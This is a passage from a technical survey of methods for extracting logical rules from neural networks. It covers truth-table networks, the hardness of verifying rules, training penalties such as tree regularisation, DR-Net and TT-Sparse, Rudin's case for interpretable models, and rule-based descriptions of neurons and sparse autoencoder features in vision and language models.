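| Adult (income) | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admissions | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

Even nine hidden units can produce thousands of exact rules. The list is long partly because the search always assigns values to the inputs in the same order. If only a tomato's size mattered but the search assigned colour first, it would split the rule "big" into two rules, "red and big" and "yellow and big".

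Lal and Mithal's conclusion that it is safe to prune the list holds for overall fidelity, but not for explaining the network's mistakes. On the nursery data, removing just 38 rules left a list that reproduced only about half of those mistakes.

Truth-table networks also restrict the network's design. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023) builds them from small blocks, each with at most nine true-or-false inputs and a true-or-false output. The calculation inside a block can be complicated, but nine inputs have only 512 combinations, so a computer can list them all and reduce the resulting table to a short DNF. The last layer adds up the votes of these rules.

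On the Adult data, a compact version had 130 rules with a total size of 673 and an accuracy of 84.2%. It was not quite exact, because a final step merges blocks whose outputs nearly always match or are nearly always opposite. A larger version reached 85.1%, but its size was 22,896. Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that a rule-based linear model learned without a network has a better trade-off between accuracy and complexity, reaching 85.2% with a size of 23.

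The method can handle far more inputs than most rule learners. On gene data with 23,689 inputs, it produced 9,472 rules and reached 83.5% accuracy. A plain linear model reached 83.3%, so the rules added little accuracy in this case.

### Why checking a rule is hard

Checking that one short rule, from any method, holds for every input is a less ambitious aim than exact conversion. Wurm proved that this problem is *co-NP-complete* for ReLU networks, whether the rule's atoms are oblique or use single inputs, and also for M-of-N rules.

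A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a counterexample, an input that meets the rule's conditions but for which the network gives a different output. Nobody knows of an equally short proof for every "yes" answer. A co-NP-complete problem is as hard as any in co-NP, so a method that always solved this one quickly would also lead to fast solutions for the scheduling and packing problems mentioned earlier.

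A counterexample's coordinates could have endless decimals, so Wurm's proof instead lists which units are active and which side of each threshold the input is on. Together, these identify one linear piece of the network's function, where linear programming can quickly find a counterexample or show that there is none.

To show that the problem is hard, Wurm starts from *satisfiability*, the question of whether any assignment of true and false makes a given CNF formula true. This is hard even when each group has only three literals. Wurm turns the formula into a network:

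1. Each variable x becomes an input between 0 and 1. One hidden value stands for x and equals 2x − 1, and another stands for "not x" and equals 1 − 2x. ReLU units raise negative values to 0.
2. For each group, the network adds up the values of its literals and cuts the total off at 1.
3. The output is the sum of the q groups minus q − 1, or 0 if this is negative. It is 1 only if every group has the value 1.

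The rule "the output is below 1 for all inputs between 0 and 1" then holds exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. For example, "(p or q) and (not p or not q)" is true when p = 1 and q = 0. Both groups have the value 1, so the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the rule fails. Adding the groups "(p or not q)" and "(not p or q)" makes the formula impossible to satisfy, so the rule holds.

Liu and colleagues showed that checking a rule can be hard even for a network with only two hidden on-off units, if the weights can be large. In their example, both units add up the same whole-number weights for the inputs that are on. One fires when the total is at least b, the other when it is at least b + 1, and the output is true when only the first fires. The rule "the output is always false" therefore holds exactly when no selection of the weights adds up to b, and deciding whether any selection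 does is another well-known hard problem.

### Consistent and exhaustive rule sets

Wurm also studied sets of rules without reference to a particular network. A set is *consistent* if some network can satisfy all its rules, and *exhaustive* if it allows at most one output for every input. Suppose one rule requires an output of 0 whenever x ≤ 0, and another requires an output of 1 whenever x is between −1 and 1. The set is not consistent because the rules conflict at x = 0, and it is not exhaustive because neither rule applies at x = 2.

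For ReLU networks, checking either property is co-NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in co-NP. In one easy case, where gaps separate the conditions of different rules and each rule allows some output, a network that obeys all the rules always exists.

A consistent set of these rules can't fully determine a ReLU network's numerical output unless that output is constant. The rules only restrict the output to fixed ranges, so wherever it changes gradually, a slightly altered network can obey the same rules. Exact trees avoid this problem because their leaves contain formulas for the output instead of ranges. Rules for class labels can also be exact, as in the example with x₁ − x₂.

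### Proving, refuting and repairing a rule

These results concern the worst case, and a solver can often settle a rule for a small network. It searches for a counterexample by considering each unit as active and as inactive, then using linear programming in each case. Suppose a method has extracted this rule from the network with h₁ and h₂:

true if x₁ > 0.74 and not x₂ > 0.25

The conditions imply that x₁ > x₂, so h₁ is active and h₂ is not. The solver therefore only has to look for a point that meets the conditions and has x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.5. It might find x₁ = 0.745 and x₂ = 0.248, which refutes the rule. Raising the first threshold to 0.75 repairs the rule, because x₁ − x₂ must then be above 0.5. The solver can prove this new version. The repaired rule is always right but incomplete, since it covers only half of the area where x₁ − x₂ > 0.5.

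Each unit that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases to check. Solvers therefore first compute the range of values each unit can take under the rule's conditions, and split only on units whose state is still uncertain. Narrow conditions usually fix the state of more units, so a specific rule tends to be easier to check than one about the whole input space.

Sometimes the ranges are enough to prove a rule. For example, if x₁ > 0.8 and x₂ ≤ 0.2, then h₁ is above 0.6 and the output must be true. Thrun's 1995 method already tested rules by narrowing such ranges, which Wurm seems to overlook in remarking that nobody had previously tried to verify extracted rules. But ranges can also be too loose. Over the whole square, h₁ and h₂ each range from 0 to 1, so the ranges alone would allow their sum to reach 2, although it never exceeds 1.

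High fidelity on a test sample does not prove that a rule holds. The counterexamples to the original rule cover only 1/20,000 of the square, so 1,000 random points would miss them all about 95% of the time. If a surrogate agrees with the network on all 1,000 points, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of inputs drawn in the same way. Disagreements within that bound are still possible, and the bound does not apply to inputs from a different source.

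## Building the penalty into the network's training

The methods described so far extract rules from a network after it has been trained. Ordinary training rewards only correct outputs, so it does not encourage behaviour that short rules can describe. The alternative is to penalise the network during training for the size of the rules it would yield. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) reasoned that this could work because a network can usually reach about the same accuracy with many different sets of weights, some of which may be much easier to describe than others.

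Such a penalty can reduce the network's accuracy, because it restricts what the network may learn. The extracted rules lose fidelity only if they still differ from the network when training ends.

### Tree regularisation

Wu and colleagues train a network to minimise

prediction loss + λ × Ω(W)

where W stands for all the network's weights. To calculate Ω(W), they grow a decision tree that imitates the network's outputs, prune it, and count how many tests an average example passes through. They prefer this *average path length* to the number of nodes because a few unusual examples can need long paths without making the tree harder to use on the rest. For example, a tree for "at least one of ten atoms is true" has a depth of 10, but if each atom is independently true half the time, the average example needs only two tests. The parity of ten atoms always needs ten.

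Training relies on *gradients*, which measure how a tiny change in each weight would alter the loss. A tiny change usually leaves the tree unchanged but occasionally alters it abruptly, so Ω has no useful gradient. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, much smaller network to estimate the path length from the weights. It learns from 50 to 100 pairs of weights W and true path lengths Ω(W) by minimising the squared error of its estimates. The pairs come from recent stages of the main training, supplemented with random weights and restarts of the training. The main network then uses the smooth estimate as its penalty.

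On a speech task, retraining the estimator increased the average time per pass through the data by less than 4%. A pass that included retraining took 3,977 seconds, compared with 2,116 seconds with an ordinary penalty, but the estimator needed retraining only every 25 passes.

In a demonstration with two inputs, the true boundary between the classes was a parabola. Strong versions of the usual penalties, which shrink the weights, gave a nearly straight boundary that fitted badly. The tree penalty gave a boundary of horizontal and vertical steps, which fitted better and can be copied by a short tree.

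The main tests used networks that read a series of measurements step by step. On data from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, the tree penalty gave an AUC (the area under the curve of hits against false alarms) 5 to 10 points higher than the usual penalties did, at average path lengths of 2 to 10. Decision trees trained without a network were usually less accurate at the same path length.

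The tree is still a surrogate, and its fidelity to the network ranged from 81% to 93% over 12 prediction tasks. A sepsis specialist found the tree for predicting mechanical ventilation sensible, but the tree for death in hospital gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that important variables were missing from the data. But predicting death in hospital also had the lowest fidelity, so the strange branches may be the tree's mistakes rather than the network's.

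In a longer follow-up, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) accept that in many fields there may be no network that is both accurate and close to one small tree. They instead use a separate tree for each region of the inputs, such as each type of intensive-care unit, and experts choose the regions.

### A network that is already a rule set

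No fidelity is lost if the network itself has the form of a DNF. DR-Net, the method from *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, has a unit for each possible clause and an output unit that joins the clauses with "or". Its inputs are atoms, which count as 1 or 0. A clause unit computes

y = Σ wᵢxᵢ − (sum of the positive weights) + 1

and fires only if y equals 1. This requires every input with a positive weight to be true and every input with a negative weight to be false. With weights of 2, −1 and 0, for instance, y is 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, which reaches 1 only if x₁ is true and x₂ is false. The clause is therefore "x₁ and not x₂", and the zero weight leaves x₃ out.

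Shortening a clause means setting weights to exactly zero, which ordinary training rarely does. DR-Net therefore gives each connection an on-off switch and learns the probability that the switch is on. With m possible clauses, the loss is

L = prediction loss + (λ/m) × (Σⱼ πⱼ + Σⱼ πⱼ Σᵢ πᵢⱼ)

where πⱼ is the probability that the output uses clause j, and πᵢⱼ is the probability that clause j uses input i. The first sum counts clauses and the double sum counts their conditions. Once the switches settle, the XOR formula contributes 2 + 4 = 6, the same size as in the column generation of Dash and colleagues.

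The switches come from *L0 regularisation*, which penalises the number of non-zero weights. The plain L0 penalty adds up all the probabilities, so it also counts conditions in clauses that the output does not use. DR-Net multiplies the probabilities of these conditions by πⱼ, so they add nothing to the penalty.

A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient either. DR-Net uses the jump to calculate outputs, but passes gradients back through it as if it were a straight slope. This is called *straight-through estimation*, and TT-Sparse, a newer method described below, also uses it. DR-Net's training alternates between improving the clauses and choosing which of them to keep.

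In the table, size is the number of clauses plus the number of conditions.

| Dataset | DR-Net: accuracy | Size | Column generation: accuracy | Size | Ordinary deep network: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 84.4% | 109.4 | 83.7% | 112.8 | 87.1% |
| Adult | 83.0% | 86.0 | 82.7% | 120.0 | 84.3% |
| FICO credit data | 69.7% | 13.8 | 68.7% | 3.4 | 70.6% |

DR-Net is between 0.9 and 2.7 points less accurate than an ordinary network. Its lead over column generation is within the margin of error, and the comparison used a modified version of that method. In their own tests, Dash and colleagues reported slightly higher accuracy than DR-Net's on MAGIC and Adult, with rule sets of similar size. Although the two papers prepared the data separately, these results give little evidence that training by gradients finds better rule sets than a direct search.

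### Relying on few concepts

In *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021), Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues penalise the number of inputs each class depends on. They call these inputs concepts because each should be something a person can recognise, such as the colour of a bird's wing. If the data are pictures, a separate network must first recognise the concepts.

For each class, the relevance γⱼ of concept j is the total absolute size of the weights leading from it. A softmax turns the relevances into shares that add up to 1:

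αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(γₗ/τ)

The network multiplies each concept by its share divided by the largest share, so the most relevant concept passes through unchanged and the others fade. The *temperature* τ controls how quickly they fade. For relevances of 3, 2 and 1, the multipliers are 1, 0.24 and 0.06 at τ = 0.7, but 1, 0.82 and 0.67 at τ = 5. The loss is

L = prediction loss + λ × Σ H(α), where H(α) = −Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ

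with one entropy term for each class. The entropy is 0 if a single concept has the whole share, and log m if m concepts share it equally. It therefore measures how many concepts a class uses, not how long the formula about them is. "p and q" costs as much as the XOR of p and q.

To extract the rules, Barbiero and colleagues keep the concepts whose multiplier is at least 0.5, round all values to true or false, and list the network's output for each pattern in the data. Each pattern with a "true" output becomes a clause. They add clauses, starting with the most common, as long as this improves accuracy on held-out examples.

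This reading is approximate. With multipliers of 1, 0.24 and 0.06, the rules would include only one concept, although the network would still receive weakened versions of the other two.

| Task | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Fidelity of the rules | Average size of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival in intensive care | 79.1% | 77.8% | 79.1% | 3.5 |
| Electoral democracies | 94.5% | 94.5% | 90.9% | 3.1 |
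| Odd and even digits | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 50 |
| 200 bird species | 93.0% | 93.1% | 99.9% | 3.7 |

DR-Net loses accuracy but keeps fidelity. Here the networks lose almost no accuracy, but the rules for intensive care differ from the network's output for about one patient in five. The rules for digits are also longer than necessary. A size of 50 could come from five clauses of ten literals each, but "1, 3, 5, 7 or 9" needs only five literals because each picture shows only one digit.

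Barbiero and colleagues considered replacing the entropy penalty with the usual penalty on absolute weights. In a small test, one class was the XOR of two inputs and another depended on two other inputs. The usual penalty left an irrelevant input with a multiplier of 0.99 for the XOR class, while the entropy penalty removed that input.

On the democracy data, raising the trade-off weight λ a thousandfold produced no clear trend, and the average rule size stayed between 1.6 and 3.3. One setting gave an average size of 1.6 in this test and 3.1 in the main experiment, so chance differences between runs affected rule size at least as much as λ did.

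### TT-Sparse

Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026), in *TT-SPARSE*, limit rule size through the network's structure. Each unit takes only k inputs, usually no more than six, and outputs 1 if their weighted sum plus a constant is above zero. A unit with six inputs has only 64 possible input patterns, so its truth table gives an exact DNF, as in the truth-table networks described earlier.

The difficult part is learning which k inputs a unit should use. Every possible connection has a score, and the unit uses the k inputs with the highest scores. This choice has no gradient, so training replaces it with a soft version when it updates the scores:

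πᵢ = σ(sᵢ/τ + c)

Here sᵢ is the score of input i, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant c makes the values πᵢ add up to k. Suppose four inputs have scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3, with k = 2 and τ = 1. Then c is 0 and the soft values are 0.95, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.05. The unit uses only the first two inputs, but the third still has some influence on the updates, so its score can rise if that input would be useful.

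The last layer computes a weighted sum of the outputs of these units and the original atoms. After training, the method also removes weak connections and retrains the remaining ones.

One heart disease model of size 15 contains three single conditions, two longer rules with 11 literals between them, and a constant of −1.04. Chest pain during exercise adds 0.97, and a flat slope in one part of the heart trace adds 1.13. A patient with both signs, and to whom nothing else in the model applies, has a total of 1.06, which the logistic function converts to a risk of 74%. Readers therefore have to add up weights to explain an output, rather than point to one satisfied clause as they could with a DNF.

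#### Exact rules and shorter rules

Soegeng and colleagues shorten each unit's formula with an exact Boolean minimiser, which can assign either label to patterns that never occur in the training data. The table shows the average formula size per unit over 28 datasets.

| Inputs per unit | Clauses, exact | Literals, exact | Clauses, unseen patterns free | Literals, unseen patterns free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
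| 2 | 1.20 | 1.73 | 1.14 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 3.02 | 1.38 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 5.57 | 1.74 | 3.40 |
| 5 | 3.63 | 10.51 | 2.22 | 5.06 |
| 6 | 5.65 | 19.24 | 2.77 | 7.13 |

For units with six inputs, free patterns reduce the formula from 19.2 literals to 7.1. Any formula shortened this way is guaranteed to match the unit only on patterns that occurred in training.

Soegeng and colleagues describe their models as exactly interpretable. The longer formulas are exact for every input, but the short ones are exact for every input only if they replace the network's units and become the model.

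#### Accuracy and size

The next table compares TT-Sparse with TabM, an opaque network that is among the best for tabular data. The scores are AUC, and size is the total number of literals, including single conditions and the constant.

| Task | Examples | TT-Sparse | Size | TabM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 768 | 82.1% | 14 | 79.6% |
| Heart disease | 918 | 93.1% | 11 | 92.4% |
| Re-arrest | 4,966 | 73.0% | 9 | 73.1% |
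| Bank marketing | 45,210 | 91.0% | 112 | 93.5% |
| Income (Adult) | 48,842 | 91.5% | 152 | 92.3% |
| Electricity | 38,474 | 88.2% | 99 | 96.7% |
| Jungle chess | 44,819 | 89.2% | 262 | 99.7% |
| Forest cover | 423,680 | 85.5% | 194 | 98.0% |

On the three small datasets, a short model matches or beats TabM. On the last three, the rules are long and still fall 8 to 12 points behind TabM. Compared with other rule learners, TT-Sparse had the best average rank on the 14 two-class tasks and came first on all seven multi-class tasks. RuleFit, an older method, ranked slightly higher on the seven regression tasks.

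Soegeng and colleagues treat a size of 50 as the limit of what people can understand, citing experiments by Lage and colleagues. But longer rule sets did not make people's answers significantly less accurate in those experiments, so the experiments established no such limit. Only 8 of the 28 models that Soegeng and colleagues list are small enough to meet the limit of 50. They disclose an affiliation with a company that sells applications of TT-Sparse.

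Limiting the inputs from the start worked better than training full connections and removing most of them later. On the diabetes data, the TT-Sparse model in this test had an AUC of 82.9% with 7 literals, while a network trained with a penalty on absolute weights and then pruned had an AUC of 67.6% with 17 literals. Soegeng and colleagues suggest that a network without the limit spreads information over all its connections, so pruning destroys much of what it has learned.

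Each unit uses a weighted sum, so it can represent only 104 of the 256 possible functions of three atoms. A single unit cannot represent XOR, but two units can together, one for each clause. Soegeng and colleagues also tried units that can represent every function, but these did worse on 24 of 27 datasets. Restricting units to weighted sums seems to prevent overfitting.

### Negation and degrees of truth

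In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) use "and" and "or" units with weights between −1 and 1. A positive weight is the probability that a condition belongs to the rule, and the size of a negative weight is the probability that the condition's negation does. Extra constants account for relevant facts that are missing from the data. The method recovered the rules for winning at tic-tac-toe from finished boards.

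*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) uses a logic in which statements can be partly true. In this logic, "x and y" has the value max(0, x + y − 1) and "x or y" has the value min(1, x + y). A unit that limits its total to between 0 and 1 computes these exactly if its weights are −1, 0 or 1 and its constant has the right value. Training therefore pushes the weights towards whole numbers. Units that end up with other combinations may translate into logic only approximately.

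On MONK-3, an artificial test about robots, the method found a rule equivalent to "neither a particular body shape nor a particular jacket colour", with 97.2% accuracy. Leandro writes that this captures the true rule, but the standard definition of MONK-3 has a second clause, for robots with a green jacket and a sword. That clause adds 12 of the 432 possible robots, or 2.8%, which matches the rule's error rate.

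### Should the rules be the model?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that decisions about matters such as parole and medical treatment should use a model that is readable from the start, not an opaque one explained later.

Part of the argument is that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model everywhere could replace it. An explanation with 90% fidelity is wrong in 10% of cases, so people cannot fully trust either the explanation or the model.

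An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while relying on different features. COMPAS is a proprietary score for predicting whether people will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal record, so the approximation could fit well even if COMPAS did not use race.

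Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. On data from a county in Florida, a CORELS list with three rules about age, sex and earlier offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin's explanation is that a finite dataset usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large, varied collection probably includes a simple one. Readable models also make mistakes in the data easier to find. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while correcting and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. Rudin accepts that readable models can take more computing and more expert work to build.

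The argument about fidelity depends on a perfect explanation being readable. NN2Rules produced 12,802 rules that matched a network exactly, and few people would find that list a usable replacement. Some errors are also easy to detect, since anyone with access to both models can run them on the same case and compare the outputs. Matching outputs do not show that the models reached them in the same way, so the objection about COMPAS stands.

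Rudin claims only that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often absent, and that no high-stakes application has yet turned out to need an opaque model. The TT-Sparse results for heart disease, diabetes and re-arrest fit this claim, although the trade-off is clear on some other tabular datasets, such as forest cover and jungle chess. Dataset size may also matter. If simple models succeed because many models fit limited data about equally well, their advantage should shrink as data accumulate, and the largest accuracy gaps do occur on large datasets.

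Replacing a network also does not help someone who needs to know what an existing one does. People who only need a good classifier, however, can use extraction to get a readable model. On MAGIC, the rules that CGXplain extracted from an ordinary network were 84.4% accurate, the same as DR-Net's, and had a size of about 20, compared with 109 for DR-Net's. As Zhou argued, their imperfect fidelity to the network does not matter for this purpose.

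## Rules over the internal features of vision and language models

A condition such as "x₁ > 0.5" is easy to understand when x₁ is a medical measurement, but not when it is the brightness of one pixel. If a cat moves slightly, the picture still shows a cat, but the pixels along its outline change. Rules for image and language models therefore usually start from hidden units and then relate those units to things people can recognise, such as objects or words, a step researchers call *grounding*.

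### How NeuroLogic works

Geng and colleagues designed NeuroLogic to work on any layer of a network without first describing the layers below it. It has four steps:

1. For each class, find the threshold at which each unit has the highest purity, and keep the purest units. Each of them provides one atom.
2. Record which of these atoms are true for each training example of the class. Every distinct pattern becomes a clause, and together the clauses form a DNF.
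3. Use a decision tree to shorten the DNF.
4. Ground each remaining atom in the input.

The DNF from step 2 accepts every training example of its class, because each example supplied a clause. But it also accepts examples of other classes that produce the same patterns, and it rejects new examples whose patterns match none of its clauses. The tree reduces both problems by keeping only the atoms that help distinguish the classes.

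How grounding works depends on the type of input. For a table of measurements, grounding is a classification task whose label is whether the atom is true. Program synthesis can search for a formula with low error and a low complexity penalty, or a tree learner can find a simpler one. For text, NeuroLogic hides one word at a time and checks whether the atom becomes false.

The paper's definition of the task for measurements has a flaw, because all its examples come from the atom's own class. If a unit is on for every member of the class and off for everything else, every example is labelled "true", and the simplest formula that fits is "always true", which would accept every input. The reported results are too good for such a formula, so the program probably also uses examples of other classes.

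### Fidelity and running time

On the small benchmarks, NeuroLogic was faster than ECLAIRE and CGXplain, but it was less faithful to the network than CGXplain on three of the four datasets.

| Dataset | NeuroLogic: fidelity | Seconds | ECLAIRE: fidelity | Seconds | CGXplain: fidelity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 90.3% | 1.2 | 91.4% | 6.2 | 92.4% | 9.1 |
| MAGIC | 90.8% | 17.0 | 87.4% | 240.0 | 91.5% | 44.6 |
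| MB-ER | 92.7% | 6.0 | 94.7% | 123.5 | 94.7% | 462.7 |
| MB-HIST | 92.0% | 2.3 | 89.4% | 174.5 | 89.1% | 285.3 |

NeuroLogic's lead on MB-HIST is smaller than the variation between its own runs (3.5 points). The times may not be directly comparable either. On XOR and MAGIC, the fidelity figures for the two older methods are identical to those that Hemker and colleagues published, so the times for those methods may come from a different computer. That could explain some of the smaller gaps, but hardly a hundredfold difference. NeuroLogic was fast mainly because it used only the last hidden layer and grew a small tree for each atom.

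Geng and colleagues used C5.0 trees for grounding in all these tests, so every atom in the final rules compares a single input with a threshold. Their grammar allows nonlinear atoms, and their objective includes the trade-off weight λ, but they report no experiments with either in the main text or the appendix. The benchmarks therefore do not show whether richer atoms would make the rules shorter or more faithful.

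### Rules for an emotion classifier

The larger test used DistilBERT, a language model with six layers and about 66 million weights that other developers had trained to classify Twitter posts as anger, joy, optimism or sadness. The accuracy of the rules rises from 38.9% in layer 1 to 80.58% in layer 6, almost matching the model's own 80.59%. The layer-6 rules range from 20 clauses for joy to 38 for sadness. They rarely contain negations, so the units seem to respond to the presence of something rather than its absence.

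The rules and the model may give different outputs despite their nearly equal accuracies, because they may be wrong about different posts. Geng and colleagues do not report fidelity for this test. It is not very surprising that layer 6 is enough, because the model's short final step computes the emotion from that layer's activations.

Grounding shows more clearly how the layers differ. Geng and colleagues grouped the words that affected each unit by their position, such as near the end of a sentence or after its subject. In layers 1 and 2, the main rule for sadness depends mostly on common words such as "the" and "i". In layers 3 and 4, "sad" appears among ordinary words like "you" and "in". In layer 6, nearly all the words are about sadness, including "lost", "depression" and "nightmare".

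However, the 80.58% figure is for rules about hidden units, which nobody can read directly. Once translated into words, the rules for sadness had an F1 score of only 0.499. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are really sad with the share of sad posts that are flagged, and has a maximum of 1. EmoLex, a fixed dictionary of emotional words, scored 0.297. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but most of the model's ability to recognise sadness is probably lost when the rules are translated into words.

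Hiding a word can show that it affects the unit, which a correlation alone cannot. But hiding one word at a time can miss words that substitute for each other. If a unit responds to either "sad" or "depressed" and a post contains both, hiding one leaves the unit on, so the test detects neither. Some results also rest on very little evidence. The purest unit for joy in layer 5 has one listed grounding, the word "today" near the start of a sentence, and hiding this word switched the unit off in only one case.

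### Describing one unit with labelled concepts

NeuroLogic looks for units that predict a class. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) instead tried to explain what each unit responds to, whether or not it matters for a particular class. They used a scene-recognition network and pictures in which people had labelled every pixel, using 1,105 concepts such as "water", "blue" and "tennis court".

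A unit in this kind of network has a separate activation for each part of a picture. Mu and Andreas counted the unit as active only where its activation was in the top 0.5% across all pictures. They then searched for a logical formula of concepts that was true in the same places. One formula they found was "(water or river) and not blue".

They measured the match by *intersection over union* (IoU). This is the number of pixels where the unit is active and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. If a unit is active on 100 pixels, a formula is true on 150, and they share 50, the IoU is 50/200 = 0.25. Ordinary fidelity would be useless here because the unit is active on only 0.5% of pixels, so a formula that was always false would agree with it on 99.5% of them despite having an IoU of 0.

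The search limits the length of the formula instead of penalising it. It starts with single concepts and keeps the ten best, then repeatedly adds one concept to each and again keeps the ten best, a procedure called *beam search*. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. For one unit, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with ten concepts reached 0.17 and showed that the unit responds to sports grounds in general, except football fields.

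Even the longer formulas leave most of the units' behaviour unexplained. If a formula and a unit cover the same number of pixels, an IoU of 0.099 means they share only 18% of those pixels. Mu and Andreas suggest that the rest could be noise, mistakes by the units, or concepts that nobody had labelled.

The researchers also inspected 128 units by eye and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while the other 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. For 28 of the meaningful units, the words in the formula had no obvious connection. For example, the unit with the formula "cradle or bus or fire escape" detected vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. A formula can therefore look arbitrary just because the right concept is missing from the dataset's labels.

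#### A test on language

Mu and Andreas applied the same method to a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The concepts were mostly words and parts of speech. One unit, which pushed the network towards "contradiction", was active when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not. Another responded when the sentences had many words in common. These shortcuts often work on the training data but have little to do with logic.

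Accuracy tended to be higher on inputs that activated well-explained units in the image network (a correlation of 0.31), but lower on such inputs in the language network (−0.60). An accurate short formula for a unit can therefore indicate a problem with the network, since a task that requires understanding two sentences should not reduce to a few words.

### Better searches and other thresholds

Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards partial formulas that look poor at first. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduced a search that always finds the best one. For each partial formula, it calculates upper and lower limits on the IoU that any extension could reach. It can skip a partial formula whose upper limit is below another's lower limit.

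Where concepts often overlapped, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of units in one image network, 23% in another and 39% in a third. For the units whose formulas changed, the average IoU rose only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in the first network, from 0.046 to 0.049 in the second, and from 0.039 to 0.041 in the third. La Rosa and Gilpin treat units below 0.04 as uninterpretable, so many of these units were near that limit even with the best formula. The weak matches therefore come mainly from the units, the concepts or the permitted formulas, much less from the search.

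The exact search took an average of 96 minutes per unit in this setting, about the same as the original beam search, while improved versions of beam search took around two minutes. The exact search is guaranteed to find the best formula only among those that use each concept once and add concepts one at a time. This excludes XOR, which needs each of its two concepts twice.

A better search can find a formula with a different meaning even when the IoU stays the same. For one unit, beam search found "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", while the exact search found "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit". The two formulas agree on every picture in the dataset because none shows a ball pit in a dining room. But the first implies that the unit would ignore a ball pit in a dining room, which nobody has tested. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations* offers a related check.

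To show what each concept in a formula contributes, *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) collects the examples in which that concept is present, the unit is active and the whole formula holds.

The choice of threshold also affects what a formula describes. For the language network, Mu and Andreas counted a unit as on at any activation above zero, instead of only in the top 0.5%. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) counts a unit as on above 60% of its highest activation and off below 20%, and ignores activations in between. In the earlier example with eight activations, this would leave out 0.4 and 0.3, the two values on either side of the purest threshold. Leaving out the hardest cases makes a formula look more accurate than it would be on all the examples.

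*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) varied how far an activation had to exceed the unit's median and found that its scores barely changed. But every setting kept only strong activations, so the result is little evidence about weak ones. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) covers more of a unit's behaviour by finding separate formulas for several ranges of activation, each between two thresholds.

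### Rules for attention features

If some units respond to several unrelated things, another option is to build atoms from the features of a *sparse autoencoder*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much larger set of values. These values are the features, and only a few are active at a time. The aim is for each feature to respond to a single concept.

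Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extracted rules for such features in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They studied its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from the current word and earlier ones. Each head assigns these words attention weights that add up to 1.

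The simplest rules are *skip-grams*, which require one word or feature at the current position and another earlier in the text. For example, one feature is active at "then" if "If" came before it. An *absence rule* adds an exception. For example, another feature responds to "com" after "://", as in a web address, but less strongly if "twitter" also appears. The word "twitter" draws attention away from "://" because the attention weights must add up to 1, so the feature receives less information about "://". The researchers confirmed this kind of effect by adding distracting words to the text, which weakened the features' activations. They also found a few *counting rules*, such as a feature that responds more strongly when "games" appears several times.

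Absence rules are easy to miss because people usually interpret a feature by looking at texts that activate it, and those texts mostly lack the distracting word. The paper's estimates of the share of features with distractors range from over a quarter to a majority.

Friedman and colleagues report that around 100 skip-grams describe most features well. Joining these with "or" gives a DNF formula with about 200 literals. Features in later layers needed more rules, and those rules still matched the features less well.

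The test was also easier than predicting activations in ordinary text. It used the 100 strongest activations of each feature and 100 cases with no activation, so it left out weak activations and made active cases much more common than they normally are. Suppose a rule fires in 95% of active cases and 5% of inactive ones. In a balanced test, 95% of its positive predictions are right, but in text where the feature is active on one word in 1,000, only about 2% of them are right.

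### Small circuits over autoencoder features

Rules can also combine autoencoder features to classify whole texts. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) applies such rules to Google's language model Gemma-2-9B on 24 tasks, such as detecting spam. Each atom in a rule is one of three conditions: a feature is active at the last word, anywhere in the text, or at least twice. Across the model's 42 layers, there are about two million possible atoms.

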